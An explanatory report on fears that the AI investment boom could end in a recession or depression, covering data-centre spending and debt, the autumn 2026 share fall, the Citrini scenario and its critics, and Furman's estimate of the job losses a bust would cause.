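# Fears of an AI-bubble depression and the evidence on AI job loss among young workers

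## What is the AI investment boom, and what do bubble, recession and depression mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks alone. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, technology companies have spent ever larger sums on the computers that run AI, and investors have bid up the shares of the firms that make, house and rent out those computers. Two worries about jobs have grown alongside the spending. Some people expect the boom to collapse and push the whole economy into a slump, perhaps one like the slump of the 1930s. Others think AI already takes work from people at the start of their careers. Most of the evidence on both is American. US federal documents since autumn 2026 call AI "super intelligence", or "SI".

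### The size of the boom

Most of the money goes into data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips, with the power and cooling they need. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman put US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces). That comes to roughly $840 billion a year. By his measure, the spending has already passed that of the late 1990s, when telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable across the country.

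Some of the 2.5 percent is unrelated to AI, since companies bought computers and built data centres long before ChatGPT. Furman therefore also measured how far the spending exceeds its 2015–2022 trend. The excess appeared in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Imported equipment accounts for about 1 percentage point of that, which is the main reason Furman's simulation shows only a small effect on American output and jobs.

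Meanwhile, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, after adjustment for construction costs, spending on new factories fell 22 percent, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell 13 percent. The cause is unclear. High interest rates, which the boom helps push up, may be holding back other building, in which case some of it would return if the boom ended. Or demand for factories and offices may be weak for other reasons, in which case other building would not make up for the lost AI investment.

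### Who pays for it

A few very large companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet, pay for much of the boom. Their older businesses bring in a lot of cash. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the latest *Financial Stability Report* from the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), says this cash reduced the big cloud companies' need to borrow, at least until 2026.

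Borrowing has since grown very quickly. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes its main figures from the same Fed report. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, about five times the $130 billion they issued in all of 2023. Such debt rose from less than 6 percent of the bonds issued by financially solid companies outside finance in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026.

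Debt is only part of what the companies have promised to pay. The Fed found that the five companies above and two chip designers, Nvidia and Broadcom, had signed more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet started. They had also committed more than $2 trillion through take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. A take-or-pay contract requires a customer to pay for an agreed amount of something, such as electricity, whether or not it uses it. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if chips or buildings are worth less than an agreed sum at a later date. The Fed governor Michael Barr expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The $3 trillion in other commitments is a ceiling that adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt.

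These promises let smaller and weaker firms borrow as well. A developer with little money of its own can finance a data centre by showing lenders a long lease signed by a tech giant. Big cloud companies and chip designers also fund their own customers. Barr estimates that they have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and cloud start-ups, some of which then spend it on the investors' own chips or computing services, according to *美联储主席警告：美国AI热潮若落空，美股恐大跌、失业率攀升* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. For Barr, whether this can last depends on whether the firms at the end of the chain earn enough from outside customers. If they do not, the debt could cause more damage than a fall in share prices alone.

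### The stock market's dependence on a few companies

Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of all US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their combined value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (NPR, 2026) reports a larger share from J.P. Morgan analysts, who found that 42 AI-related companies produced around two-thirds of the gains since early 2024 in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The two figures differ because they start at different dates and count different firms. Both probably overstate AI's contribution, since they include the whole rise in the value of companies such as Amazon, which is also a retailer.

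### The share-price fall of autumn 2026

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.95 on 6 October 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which gives more weight to technology companies, also closed at a record, 27,599.79 (The Straits Times, *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings*, 2026).

Technology shares then slid for the rest of the month. By 2 November the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, had dropped at least 10 percent from a recent peak. Traders call a 10 percent fall a correction and a 20 percent fall a bear market. MarketWatch, in *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026), quoted a strategist who blamed investors' doubts about their earlier assumptions on AI. The index had recovered from its two earlier corrections in 2026, so a correction by itself is weak evidence that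 a boom has ended.

The S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent as investors sold AI shares after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence. On Friday 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28 percent and lost all its gains for the year, Nvidia fell 14 percent, and the S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent in its seventh losing day in a row, according to *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (Inquisitr, 2026). The Nasdaq-100 was briefly in a bear market.

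Prices have since recovered part of the loss. The S&P 500 closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On 4 December it fell again, to 7,297.07, and the Nasdaq Composite fell to 24,187.18, according to preliminary data in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The S&P 500 is now 6.7 percent below its 6 October close, and the Nasdaq Composite is 12.4 percent below.

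Rising interest rates contributed to the fall, since the Fed is raising them to bring down inflation and higher rates tend to push down all share prices. But the pattern of the losses suggests that doubt about AI also contributed. On 4 December, more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even as the index lost about 1.5 percent, according to the Associated Press article *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia and Broadcom each lost about 8 percent that day, after a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets.

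### Bubble

A bubble exists when asset prices are far above what later earnings can justify and stay there because buyers expect further rises. Suppose a share costs $200 and the company earns $4 a year per share. If earnings stay at $4, the company will take fifty years to earn back the price. If they climb to $20 within a few years, $200 was a reasonable price. Well-informed people can disagree about whether a bubble exists while prices are still high because they don't yet know what later earnings will be.

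Strong current earnings are only limited evidence against a bubble. In October analysts expected the profits of the technology companies in the S&P 500 to be 66.5 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, which suggests that share prices don't rest on hope alone. But the Fed still considers shares expensive by historical standards, and part of the profit comes from the boom itself. When a cloud company buys chips, the chip designer books the sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. This raises total reported profits while spending grows, and they would fall if spending stopped.

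The financial historian Charles Kindleberger described in 1978 how bubbles tend to develop. A new technology or some other big change gives investors a good reason for optimism, they become too optimistic and borrow to bet more, and when prices fall the debts remain. This can happen even when the technology is as important as its backers believe. Railways transformed the American economy, but the collapse of the railway boom still set off the Panic of 1873.

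### Recession and depression

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when one began and ended. It looks at employment, incomes, spending and industrial output, and often decides many months later. In December 2008, for example, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. Many other countries define a recession more roughly, as two consecutive quarters of falling GDP.

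No official body decides what counts as a depression. The word means a much deeper and longer slump than a recession, and the usual example is the 1930s. The table compares that decade with the three most recent US slumps, using unemployment rates from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and recession lengths from the NBER.

| Slump | Unemployment at the start | Peak | When it peaked | Length of recession |
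|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 3.2% (1929 average) | 24.9% | 1933 (average) | 43 months |
| 2001–03 | 4.3% | 6.3% | June 2003 | 8 months |
| 2008–10 | 5.0% | 10.0% | October 2009 | 18 months |
| 2020 | 3.5% | 14.8% | April 2020 | 2 months |

The figures for the 1930s are less reliable than the others. Monthly household surveys began only in 1940, so statisticians reconstructed the earlier figures, counting people on government work-relief schemes as unemployed. Counting those people as employed lowers the 1933 unemployment rate to about 21 percent, still about twice the peak after the 2008 financial crisis.

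How long unemployment stays high matters as much as how high it gets. In April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, unemployment was about as high as in 1937, but it had fallen below 7 percent by December. During the Depression, it stayed above 14 percent in every year from 1931 through 1939. The 2001–03 row covers the period after the last big technology bust, that of the dot-com companies, and shows the lowest peak of the four.

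### What the unemployment rate counts

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force, meaning everyone who is working or looking for work, that is unemployed. Each month government interviewers survey about 60,000 American households about what their members did in a particular week. Anyone who did at least an hour of paid work that week counts as employed. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available to start one and have looked for one in the previous four weeks, though workers on temporary layoff count without looking. Everyone else is outside the labour force and isn't included in the rate.

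So the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding a job. If 96 out of 100 people work and 4 are looking for work, the rate is 4 percent. If one of the four gives up, that person is no longer counted, so 3 out of 99 are looking and the rate drops to about 3 percent. A graduate who goes back to university because no one is hiring drops out of the count in the same way.

The monthly count of jobs comes from a separate survey, which asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. The job count and the unemployment rate can conflict, as they did in November 2026, when employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added but the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent. Such surveys have sampling error, so a conflict in one month does not mean much.

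### How employment can stall without layoffs

Employment grows when employers hire more people than they lose. Economists call these losses separations, whether people are dismissed or leave by choice. Hires and separations are both far larger than the net change in employment. In 2025 US employers hired roughly 5 million people a month and lost about as many, most of whom quit.

An employer can therefore shrink without dismissing anyone. If 20 people leave a firm of 1,000 each month and it replaces only 15 of them, it has 940 staff after a year. The people who lose out are those who would have filled the other 60 posts. They are often young, because people looking for a first job depend on new hiring more than people already in work do. When employers across an economy hire and dismiss few people, economists call it a low-hire, low-fire market. Layoff figures look healthy in such a market,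 and so can vacancy counts, because they measure advertised jobs rather than hires. US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026, the most since May 2024.

### AI exposure

To study AI's effect on jobs, researchers estimate each occupation's AI exposure, which is how much of its work AI could do or is already used for. Some start from the task lists that the US Labor Department publishes for hundreds of occupations. A customer service representative, for example, answers questions about bills, takes orders, calms angry callers and decides on unusual refunds. The researchers judge whether AI could do each task or greatly speed it up. If it could do so for six out of ten equally important tasks, the exposure is 60 percent. A roofer would score close to zero. Other researchers start from records of what people ask AI systems to do and match those requests to the same task lists.

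A high score does not mean that the job will disappear. If representatives can handle twice as many calls, their employer might keep half the staff, or keep everyone and answer the phone faster. Each occupation has a single score, so a 23-year-old in the first month on the job and a colleague with twenty years of experience get the same one, even if the beginner does mostly the tasks that AI does well.

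### "AI fails to pay" and "AI replaces workers" are different events

In an AI bust, companies earn too little from AI to justify what they spent on it. Investment and share prices fall, households and firms spend less, and people lose jobs across the economy, including builders and shop workers whose tasks AI cannot do. If AI instead works well enough for employers to need fewer people, the job losses fall on occupations whose tasks it can do, and output can keep growing.

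In a speech on 16 November 2026, Fed chair Kevin Warsh described three scenarios that Fed staff have begun to model, and stressed that none is a forecast. In the first, AI raises productivity and workers share widely in the gains. In the second, growth also speeds up, but automation removes many jobs faster than the labour market can adjust, and unemployment rises. In the third, AI investment disappoints, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more sharply. Because unemployment rises in both the second and third scenarios, telling them apart also requires looking at economic growth.

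The two events can also happen together. The technology analyst Benedict Evans has warned that companies with similar AI models may undercut each other until little profit remains. Investors would then lose money on a technology that every employer could use cheaply.

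## Who is warning of a depression, and what do they claim?

Hardly any of the people warning about AI and the economy use the word "depression", and they start from opposite assumptions. Gary Gensler, Kristalina Georgieva and Jared Bernstein worry that AI will earn too little and that the end of the investment boom will drag down the rest of the economy. Citrini Research, a small firm that writes for investors, imagined AI working so well that the people it replaced stopped spending. A few others fear both.

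### Warnings that AI will disappoint

Gensler chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2021 to 2025. In a CNN interview in November 2026, he said that AI was already a bubble and could cause a recession before the 2028 presidential election. The Express Tribune's *Former Wall Street regulator warns AI bubble could burst, trigger recession* (2026) reports that he compared the boom with those in railways, electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. Each time, investors paid for the infrastructure before the revenue arrived, and spending eventually levelled off and shrank.

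财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫，或在2028年大选前破裂并引发衰退* (2026) gives a fuller account of his reasoning. Gensler thinks spending on chips and data centres has outrun profits, and that lenders' true exposure is hard to see because companies fund their own customers and keep some debts off their balance sheets. He expects the technology giants to survive, but thinks some of the cloud companies that borrow heavily to buy computing power and rent it to AI developers could go bankrupt. He predicts a recession like the one after the dot-com crash, milder than that of 2008. His newsletter, Power and Consequences (2026), in *Agents of Tech*, gives a slightly later window for "some breakage", 18 to 30 months from November 2026, ending in the spring of 2029.

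Unemployment rose by 2 percentage points after the dot-com crash. The same rise today would take it from 4 percent to about 6 percent. Gensler has no published model behind his forecast. Of the booms he cites, the internet boom ended in a mild recession, while the Great Depression followed the boom of the 1920s. He has good reason to expect a downturn based on this history, but it is little help in predicting how deep the downturn would be.

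Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), told an IMF event in November that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg". *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she was talking about circular financing, in which a small group of technology companies invest in one another and buy one another's products. The IMF puts it at more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. Fed governor Michael Barr counted only $100 billion, probably because his figure covered fewer kinds of deal. Circular financing makes it hard to tell how much AI outside customers want. Georgieva fears that investors will suddenly lose confidence and pull out.

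Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, gave his warning a year earlier. In *Warning: Our Stock Market Is Looking Like a Bubble*, a *New York Times* opinion article, Bernstein and Cummings (2025) pointed to the dot-com recession and the 2008 housing crisis, both of which followed investors' enthusiasm for a new idea. The S&P 500 was then at about 6,650 and is now at about 7,300, even after the autumn's losses, so anyone who sold shares on reading the article has so far missed out on gains. The article may still be right about a bubble, but such a diagnosis helps little with timing.

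Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, points out that the demand behind trillions of dollars of planned AI infrastructure comes increasingly from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If either cut its spending, chipmakers, data-centre operators and their lenders would suffer. By contrast, the market strategist Ed Yardeni calls AI a "self-correcting bubble", because worry about high prices keeps them from rising out of control. He also notes that chipmakers' shares are now cheaper, relative to profits, than the market as a whole. That is reassuring only if the profits last, and they come from the spending that Gensler expects to fall. A low price relative to this year's profits can also mean that investors expect lower profits next year.

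### A warning that AI will succeed

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the investor Alap Shah and published on 22 February 2026, is written as a memo from June 2028. Its news headlines, company results and quotations, including one attributed to Warsh, are invented. The authors introduced it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

1. **Software.** By late 2025, AI coding tools let a good developer copy the main functions of a mid-sized business program in a few weeks. Customers use this to bargain, and one gets a 30 percent discount. Software companies dismiss staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and a client that cuts 15 percent of its workforce also cancels 15 percent of its software licences.
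2. **Other office work.** A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Dismissed workers buy less. The companies that sell to them earn less and automate further to protect their profits.
3. **Middlemen.** AI agents that shop for consumers compare every price and never get bored. Travel sites, insurers that relied on customers not shopping around, delivery apps and card companies all lose income. Estate agents' commission for representing a buyer falls from 2.5–3 percent of the price to under 1 percent.
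4. **Spending.** A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down wages in the jobs they move into. Professionals who still have work save more in case they are next. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.
5. **Debt.** Software companies that private-equity firms bought with borrowed money begin to default, among them Zendesk, with $5 billion of loans. Life insurers turn out to hold much of this debt, and markets crash in November 2027. By mid-2028 lenders are worried about the $13 trillion mortgage market, since even borrowers with excellent credit counted on salaries that no longer exist.

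At the end, unemployment is 10.2 percent and still rising, and the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak.

In Citrini's loop, the cause of the slump doesn't fade as it does in an ordinary recession. When builders put up too many houses, they stop, interest rates fall, and building eventually resumes. But AI keeps getting better and cheaper, and companies pay for it with the wages they save, so a slump gives them more reason to buy it.

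The memo's scenario requires very large job losses. Unemployment was about 4.3 percent when the memo came out, so a rise to 10.2 percent would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. If they all came from office jobs, about one in eight of those jobs would disappear in little more than two years. The spending estimate is also a stretch. Citrini says white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending and estimates that a 2 percent fall in their employment would cut such spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if the people who lost their jobs had average discretionary spending for white-collar workers and stopped all of it, the drop would be only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from job losses being concentrated among the highest earners and from everyone else saving more out of caution.

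Some of the scenario's dates have already passed. Citrini's memo put the S&P 500 close to 8,000 in October 2026, and the index reached a record 7,819 that month. The memo also had job openings falling below 5.5 million by then, but they rose to 7.7 million. It was nearly right about share prices, which many optimists also expected to rise, but so far it has been badly wrong about the labour market, which its argument depends on.

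### Objections to the Citrini scenario

The best-known reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), came two days later from Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argued that companies adopt technology slowly. Daily use of generative AI at work was roughly stable in survey data, and advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. He also argued that automating office work on the scale Citrini described would need vastly more computing power. That demand would push up the price, and employers would stop replacing people once computing cost more than the worker.

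Both arguments are about speed and may weaken with time. The adoption figures are now ten months old. The price of computing depends on how fast companies build data centres, and they are building them at a record pace, so a limit on automation in 2026 may no longer apply in 2028.

Flight also makes an accounting argument. GDP is the sum of household, business and government spending, plus exports minus imports, so if AI raises output, spending or net exports must rise too. Citrini had written of "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the statistics but never reaches ordinary people, and Flight replied that output can't surge while total demand collapses. He is right about that, but Citrini's story mostly avoids the contradiction, because GDP grows at first, while AI investment booms, and then shrinks once consumers cut back.

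Whether total spending would shrink depends on what happens to the money that used to go to wages. The company in Citrini's example saves $30 million on staff and spends $15 million more on AI, which leaves $15 million in extra profit. The workers might have spent 90 percent of their lost pay, or $27 million. If the AI supplier spends all of its $15 million, shareholders have to spend or invest $12 million of theirs to keep total spending level. If they spend or invest only $3 million, total spending falls by $9 million. And if the supplier buys imported chips, part of its spending supports jobs abroad. So a fall in demand is possible, but only if much of the money goes unspent or leaves the country.

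Flight said a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, almost complete replacement of human labour, no government response, few new investment opportunities for the profits, and no limit on computing power. The condition about replacing labour is too strict, since Citrini's 10.2 percent unemployment requires replacing only about an eighth of office workers. The condition about government is easier to defend, because Congress passed large relief packages in both 2009 and 2020, and it would be odd for a government facing 10 percent unemployment to do nothing.

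The economist Paul Krugman reached a similar verdict in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He couldn't think of a case in which technology had caused an economic crisis by destroying an industry. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years, with little effect on the wider economy. If AI makes things cheaper, he argued, customers have more to spend elsewhere. The 1990s technology boom caused a recession, but only when it ended. Krugman described the memo as mainly about middlemen, which understates its argument, since layoffs drive its central loop.

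Krugman allowed one exception. If the people or companies that lose from AI carry heavy debts, they may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence of this. Citrini tries to supply it in its chapters on software loans and mortgages, so the two sides disagree less about economic theory than about how indebted the losers would be.

Citrini also has some support from history. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for the decades around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages did not. The investor Paul Kedrosky suggested that something similar could happen with AI. But Britain's output kept growing, so the precedent supports Citrini's claim about stagnant pay but not its claim about a collapse.

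### Critics who fear the bust and doubt the displacement

Some critics on the left accept warnings of a financial bust but reject warnings that AI will displace workers on a mass scale. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) that language models were close to their peak, that more data centres would not improve them much, and that a speculative bubble was about to burst. Writers at the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, a network of legal scholars, likewise see the bust as the real danger and dismiss talk of mass displacement as industry hype.

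AI companies need investors to believe in enormous future revenues, and other companies' wage bills are among the few sources large enough to provide them. A prediction that AI will replace half of all office workers is therefore also a sales pitch. It can suit employers too, because blaming AI for layoffs sounds better than admitting to weak sales or overhiring.

But a self-serving claim can still be true, and Storm's technical argument is weaker now that AI models have improved enormously. His financial argument doesn't depend on the technical one, because a company can build excellent models and still fail to earn back what it spent on them.

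### Both at once

Both dangers could occur together, because a crash would bankrupt companies without erasing the technology. After the telecom crash of 2001, the fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground and became cheap to use. If AI companies went bust, their models and data centres would pass to new owners who paid less for them and could charge less. Employers would be short of revenue just as AI got cheaper, and some research suggests that firms automate more in recessions.

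This combination also comes closer to Krugman's exception. Displaced workers, indebted AI companies and their lenders would all cut back at the same time, with no investment boom to offset the cutbacks. In Citrini's memo, by contrast, the boom never ends, and Nvidia is still reporting record revenue in the middle of the slump.

The combined case is the least developed of the three. Its supporters mostly describe how it could happen and don't say how likely it is or how high unemployment would go.

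### How Warsh's scenarios keep them apart

The Fed chair, Kevin Warsh, set out his three scenarios on 16 November, the day CNN published Gensler's interview. He was opening a conference of a Fed task force that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen helps to lead. Rugaber (2026) notes in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh spent more time on the downsides of AI than he had in earlier speeches.

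In Warsh's two bad scenarios, growth stays strong if AI displaces workers but slows if AI disappoints. He called the rise in unemployment after a disappointment "more notable", and Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes him on what would follow: "In time, the economy would recover, but without the productivity gains."

Warsh expects AI's failure to cause more unemployment than its success would, but he expects the damage from failure to be temporary. Citrini's scenario doesn't fit this view, because in it AI succeeds and the economy shrinks. The Fed's staff pair displacement with fast growth, so they in effect agree with Flight and Krugman on whether demand would hold up.

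Warsh also did not include a scenario in which AI disappoints investors and displaces workers at the same time. He acknowledged that many other outcomes were possible, "probably including one that will prove most accurate" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

### Who says "depression"?

Gensler forecasts a recession. The economist Dean Baker compares AI with the housing bubble, which led to the Great Recession and years of high unemployment. PC Gamer's *'I know a bubble when I see one'* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren says the AI bubble is four times the size of the housing bubble and that Americans can't afford "another economic catastrophe", meaning another 2008. Even the 10.2 percent unemployment in Citrini's memo is about the same as the October 2009 peak of 10.0 percent, and far below the 24.9 percent of 1933. It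 would be a depression only if unemployment kept climbing or stayed that high for years, which the memo leaves open.

Some popular commentators do use the word "depression". Robert Kiyosaki, who wrote the personal-finance book *Rich Dad Poor Dad*, warned in April 2025 that the United States might be heading for a "Greater Depression". He blamed debt and rising unemployment, not AI, and he has predicted major crashes for many years.

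Headlines account for some of the alarm. Wilkins (2026) reported Gensler's interview for the technology site Futurism in *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"*, and The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) covered the memo. The table compares these two headlines and two others with the words of the people concerned.

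| Who | Headline | Their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Gensler | Futurism: AI is "Set to Pop and Cause Economic Catastrophe" | "a soft recession or something more dramatic" |
| Gensler | The Express Tribune: bubble "could burst, trigger recession" | The same interview |
| Georgieva | Futurism: "Economists Horrified" | A wobble "can lead to financial stability troubles" |
| Citrini Research | The Online Citizen: "warns of 2028 economic collapse" | "a scenario, not a prediction" |

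Gensler's "something more dramatic" could include a severe crisis, so the Futurism headline exaggerates a possibility he did raise. The Express Tribune headline is accurate. The headline on Georgieva's remarks presents one official's conditional warning as horror among several economists.

The Online Citizen's headline differs most from its source. Near the end of the memo, the narrator writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse", in a passage james22 copied to an investors' forum (*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). Citrini also did not act as if it expected a collapse. *Macro Memo* (Citrini, 2026), published that June, described the firm as "medium-term bullish on the US economy and US equities".

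### What published forecasts show

No forecaster with a published model appears to predict a depression. The Federal Reserve's *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026) gives Fed policymakers' June outlook, with unemployment at about 4.3 percent. In its *Monthly Economic Outlook*, U.S. Bank forecasts that unemployment will stay in the low 4 percent range into 2028, because layoffs are rare and the labour force is growing slowly.

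This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such forecasts describe the single most likely path, and a severe slump is almost never the most likely path, even when the risk of one is high. Forecasters also have a poor record on ordinary recessions. *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (Prakash Loungani, 2001) examined 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s and found that forecasters had predicted only two a year ahead. A better way to judge the danger is to assume that AI investment and share prices collapse and then calculate how many jobs would be lost, as Furman and other economists have done.

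## How much unemployment would a fall in AI investment and share prices cause?

Published estimates of a bust's effect, converted into US unemployment, range from a rise of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to about 1.5 points. The largest would take the rate from 4 percent to roughly 5.5 percent, below the 6.3 percent that followed the dot-com crash. The estimates vary because economists make different assumptions about how far share prices would fall and how households would react.

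A bust would reduce employment in two main ways. Companies would order fewer chips and build fewer data centres, and households whose shares had lost value would spend less.

### The investment channel

GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, $75 million of it on servers and network gear from Asia. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $75 million for imports, so GDP rises by $25 million, the value of the work done by American builders, electricians and suppliers. If the company cancels the project, American GDP loses that $25 million and Asian factories lose $75 million in sales.

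Furman assumes the same 75 percent import share for the boom as a whole. About 90 percent of computer spending and 80 percent of communications equipment spending goes abroad, but only about 10 percent of construction spending does. Trade data suggest that the overall share could be even higher, in which case a bust would cost Americans less.

The spending above the 2015–2022 trend, 1.3 percent of GDP, comes to about $440 billion a year. If all of it stopped, foreign suppliers would lose about $330 billion in orders and American producers about $110 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Companies that had bought too many chips might cut further, below that trend. But even if all $840 billion of spending on data centres and their equipment stopped, which no forecaster expects, American producers would lose about $210 billion, or 0.6 percent of GDP, at the same import share.

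The economist Menzie Chinn reached a similar view in *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), a post on his blog Econbrowser. He showed that imports of computers and chips cancel much of what computer and software investment adds to quarterly growth, so an end to the investment boom alone would be "close to a wash" for GDP.

The larger the boom becomes, the more damage a collapse could do. Furman expects above-trend spending to reach 1.6 percent of GDP by the end of 2026. If it stays there, GDP will be about 0.45 percent higher at the end of 2028 than it would have been without the boom. If it keeps rising by half a percent of GDP a year, GDP will be about 0.7 percent higher. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局*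 (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

The fall might also be gradual. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, points out that data centres take years to build, so developers would probably finish the ones they have started even if they planned fewer new ones. His argument assumes that businesses and households keep buying more AI services, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). That is a big assumption, because weak demand for AI is one of the most likely causes of a bust, and a developer with no tenant for a half-built data centre has much less reason to finish it.

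### The wealth channel

People spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. Bigot and Espic (2026) give three reasons in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a note for the French central bank. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer over their lifetimes even if they sell nothing, they can borrow more easily, and they see less need to save for emergencies.

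Bigot and Espic estimate that rising wealth produced about half of the 2.1 percent growth in US household spending in 2025. The economy could therefore slow even if share prices only stopped rising, because household spending growth would eventually drop by about a percentage point. If share prices fell, the loss of wealth would reduce spending, and growth would slow by more.

The effect is stronger in the United States than in most countries because Americans hold so much of their wealth in shares. Shares made up nearly 40 percent of US households' gross wealth in 2025, compared with 15 percent in France.

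To calculate the damage from a crash, economists need to know how much households cut their annual spending for each dollar of wealth they lose. *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026), from France's statistics office, INSEE, cites a standard estimate of about 3 cents. The Fed puts the figure at 2.7 cents since 2012, down from 3.3 cents before, mainly because rich people now hold more of the wealth, and they change their spending less for each dollar they gain or lose. Chinn's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?*, on Econbrowser, names Beach, Gamber and Moran as the Fed researchers whose work Bigot and Espic used.

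INSEE's own figure is about 1 cent. It estimates that share and other financial wealth added 0.2 percentage points to the growth of US household spending in 2025, about a fifth of what Bigot and Espic found for the same country and year. INSEE also found that households adjust slowly, closing only about 6 percent of the gap between their actual and desired spending each quarter. At that pace, they make little more than a fifth of the adjustment in the first year.

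But INSEE's equation accounts for only 1.7 points of the 2.6 percent growth in spending, and share wealth could explain part of the rest. The researchers, though, suspect that 0.2 points is too high, since the gains went mostly to very well-off households. So 2.7 cents seems a reasonable middle estimate, though the true figure could plausibly be half that or somewhat above 2.7 cents.

A dollar lost on shares reduces spending less than a dollar lost on housing. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, estimates that spending changes by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth and by two or three times as much for each dollar of housing wealth. About half of the wealth that Americans lost in the 2008 crisis was in housing, so a loss of the same size in shares alone would do less harm. But Americans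 now have much more money in shares than they did then, and according to Oxford Economics' *US Consumers still riding the “wealth effect” coattails* (2025), shares now drive spending more than housing does.

### Furman's simulation

Furman combined both channels in FRB/US, a model that Fed staff have used since 1996 to make forecasts and test policies. Its 284 equations describe households, companies, the government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data. Furman first adjusted the equations so that the model exactly reproduced what happened. Then he removed the data-centre boom, ran the model again and compared the result with what happened.

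By his estimate, the investment boom had raised GDP by 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point by the third quarter of 2026. Including the rise in AI share prices, the totals were 0.6 percent and 0.3 points, so share prices had lowered unemployment at least as much as investment had.

In the model, a fall has about the same effect as a rise of the same size. Furman calculates that if the boom ended and the AI share gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, "nothing resembling a recession". Unemployment would rise by about 0.3 points, to 4.3 percent, putting about 500,000 more people out of work.

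Several assumptions keep the unemployment estimate low. Furman uses the model's default rule, in which the Fed responds gradually to inflation and output, so it would cut interest rates in a bust. In the boom, it set them about 0.35 percentage points higher than it otherwise would have. He also attributes the share gains to investors expecting higher company profits, so in the reverse case they become less optimistic but don't panic. In his bust, share prices lose only what AI added, though real crashes often go further.

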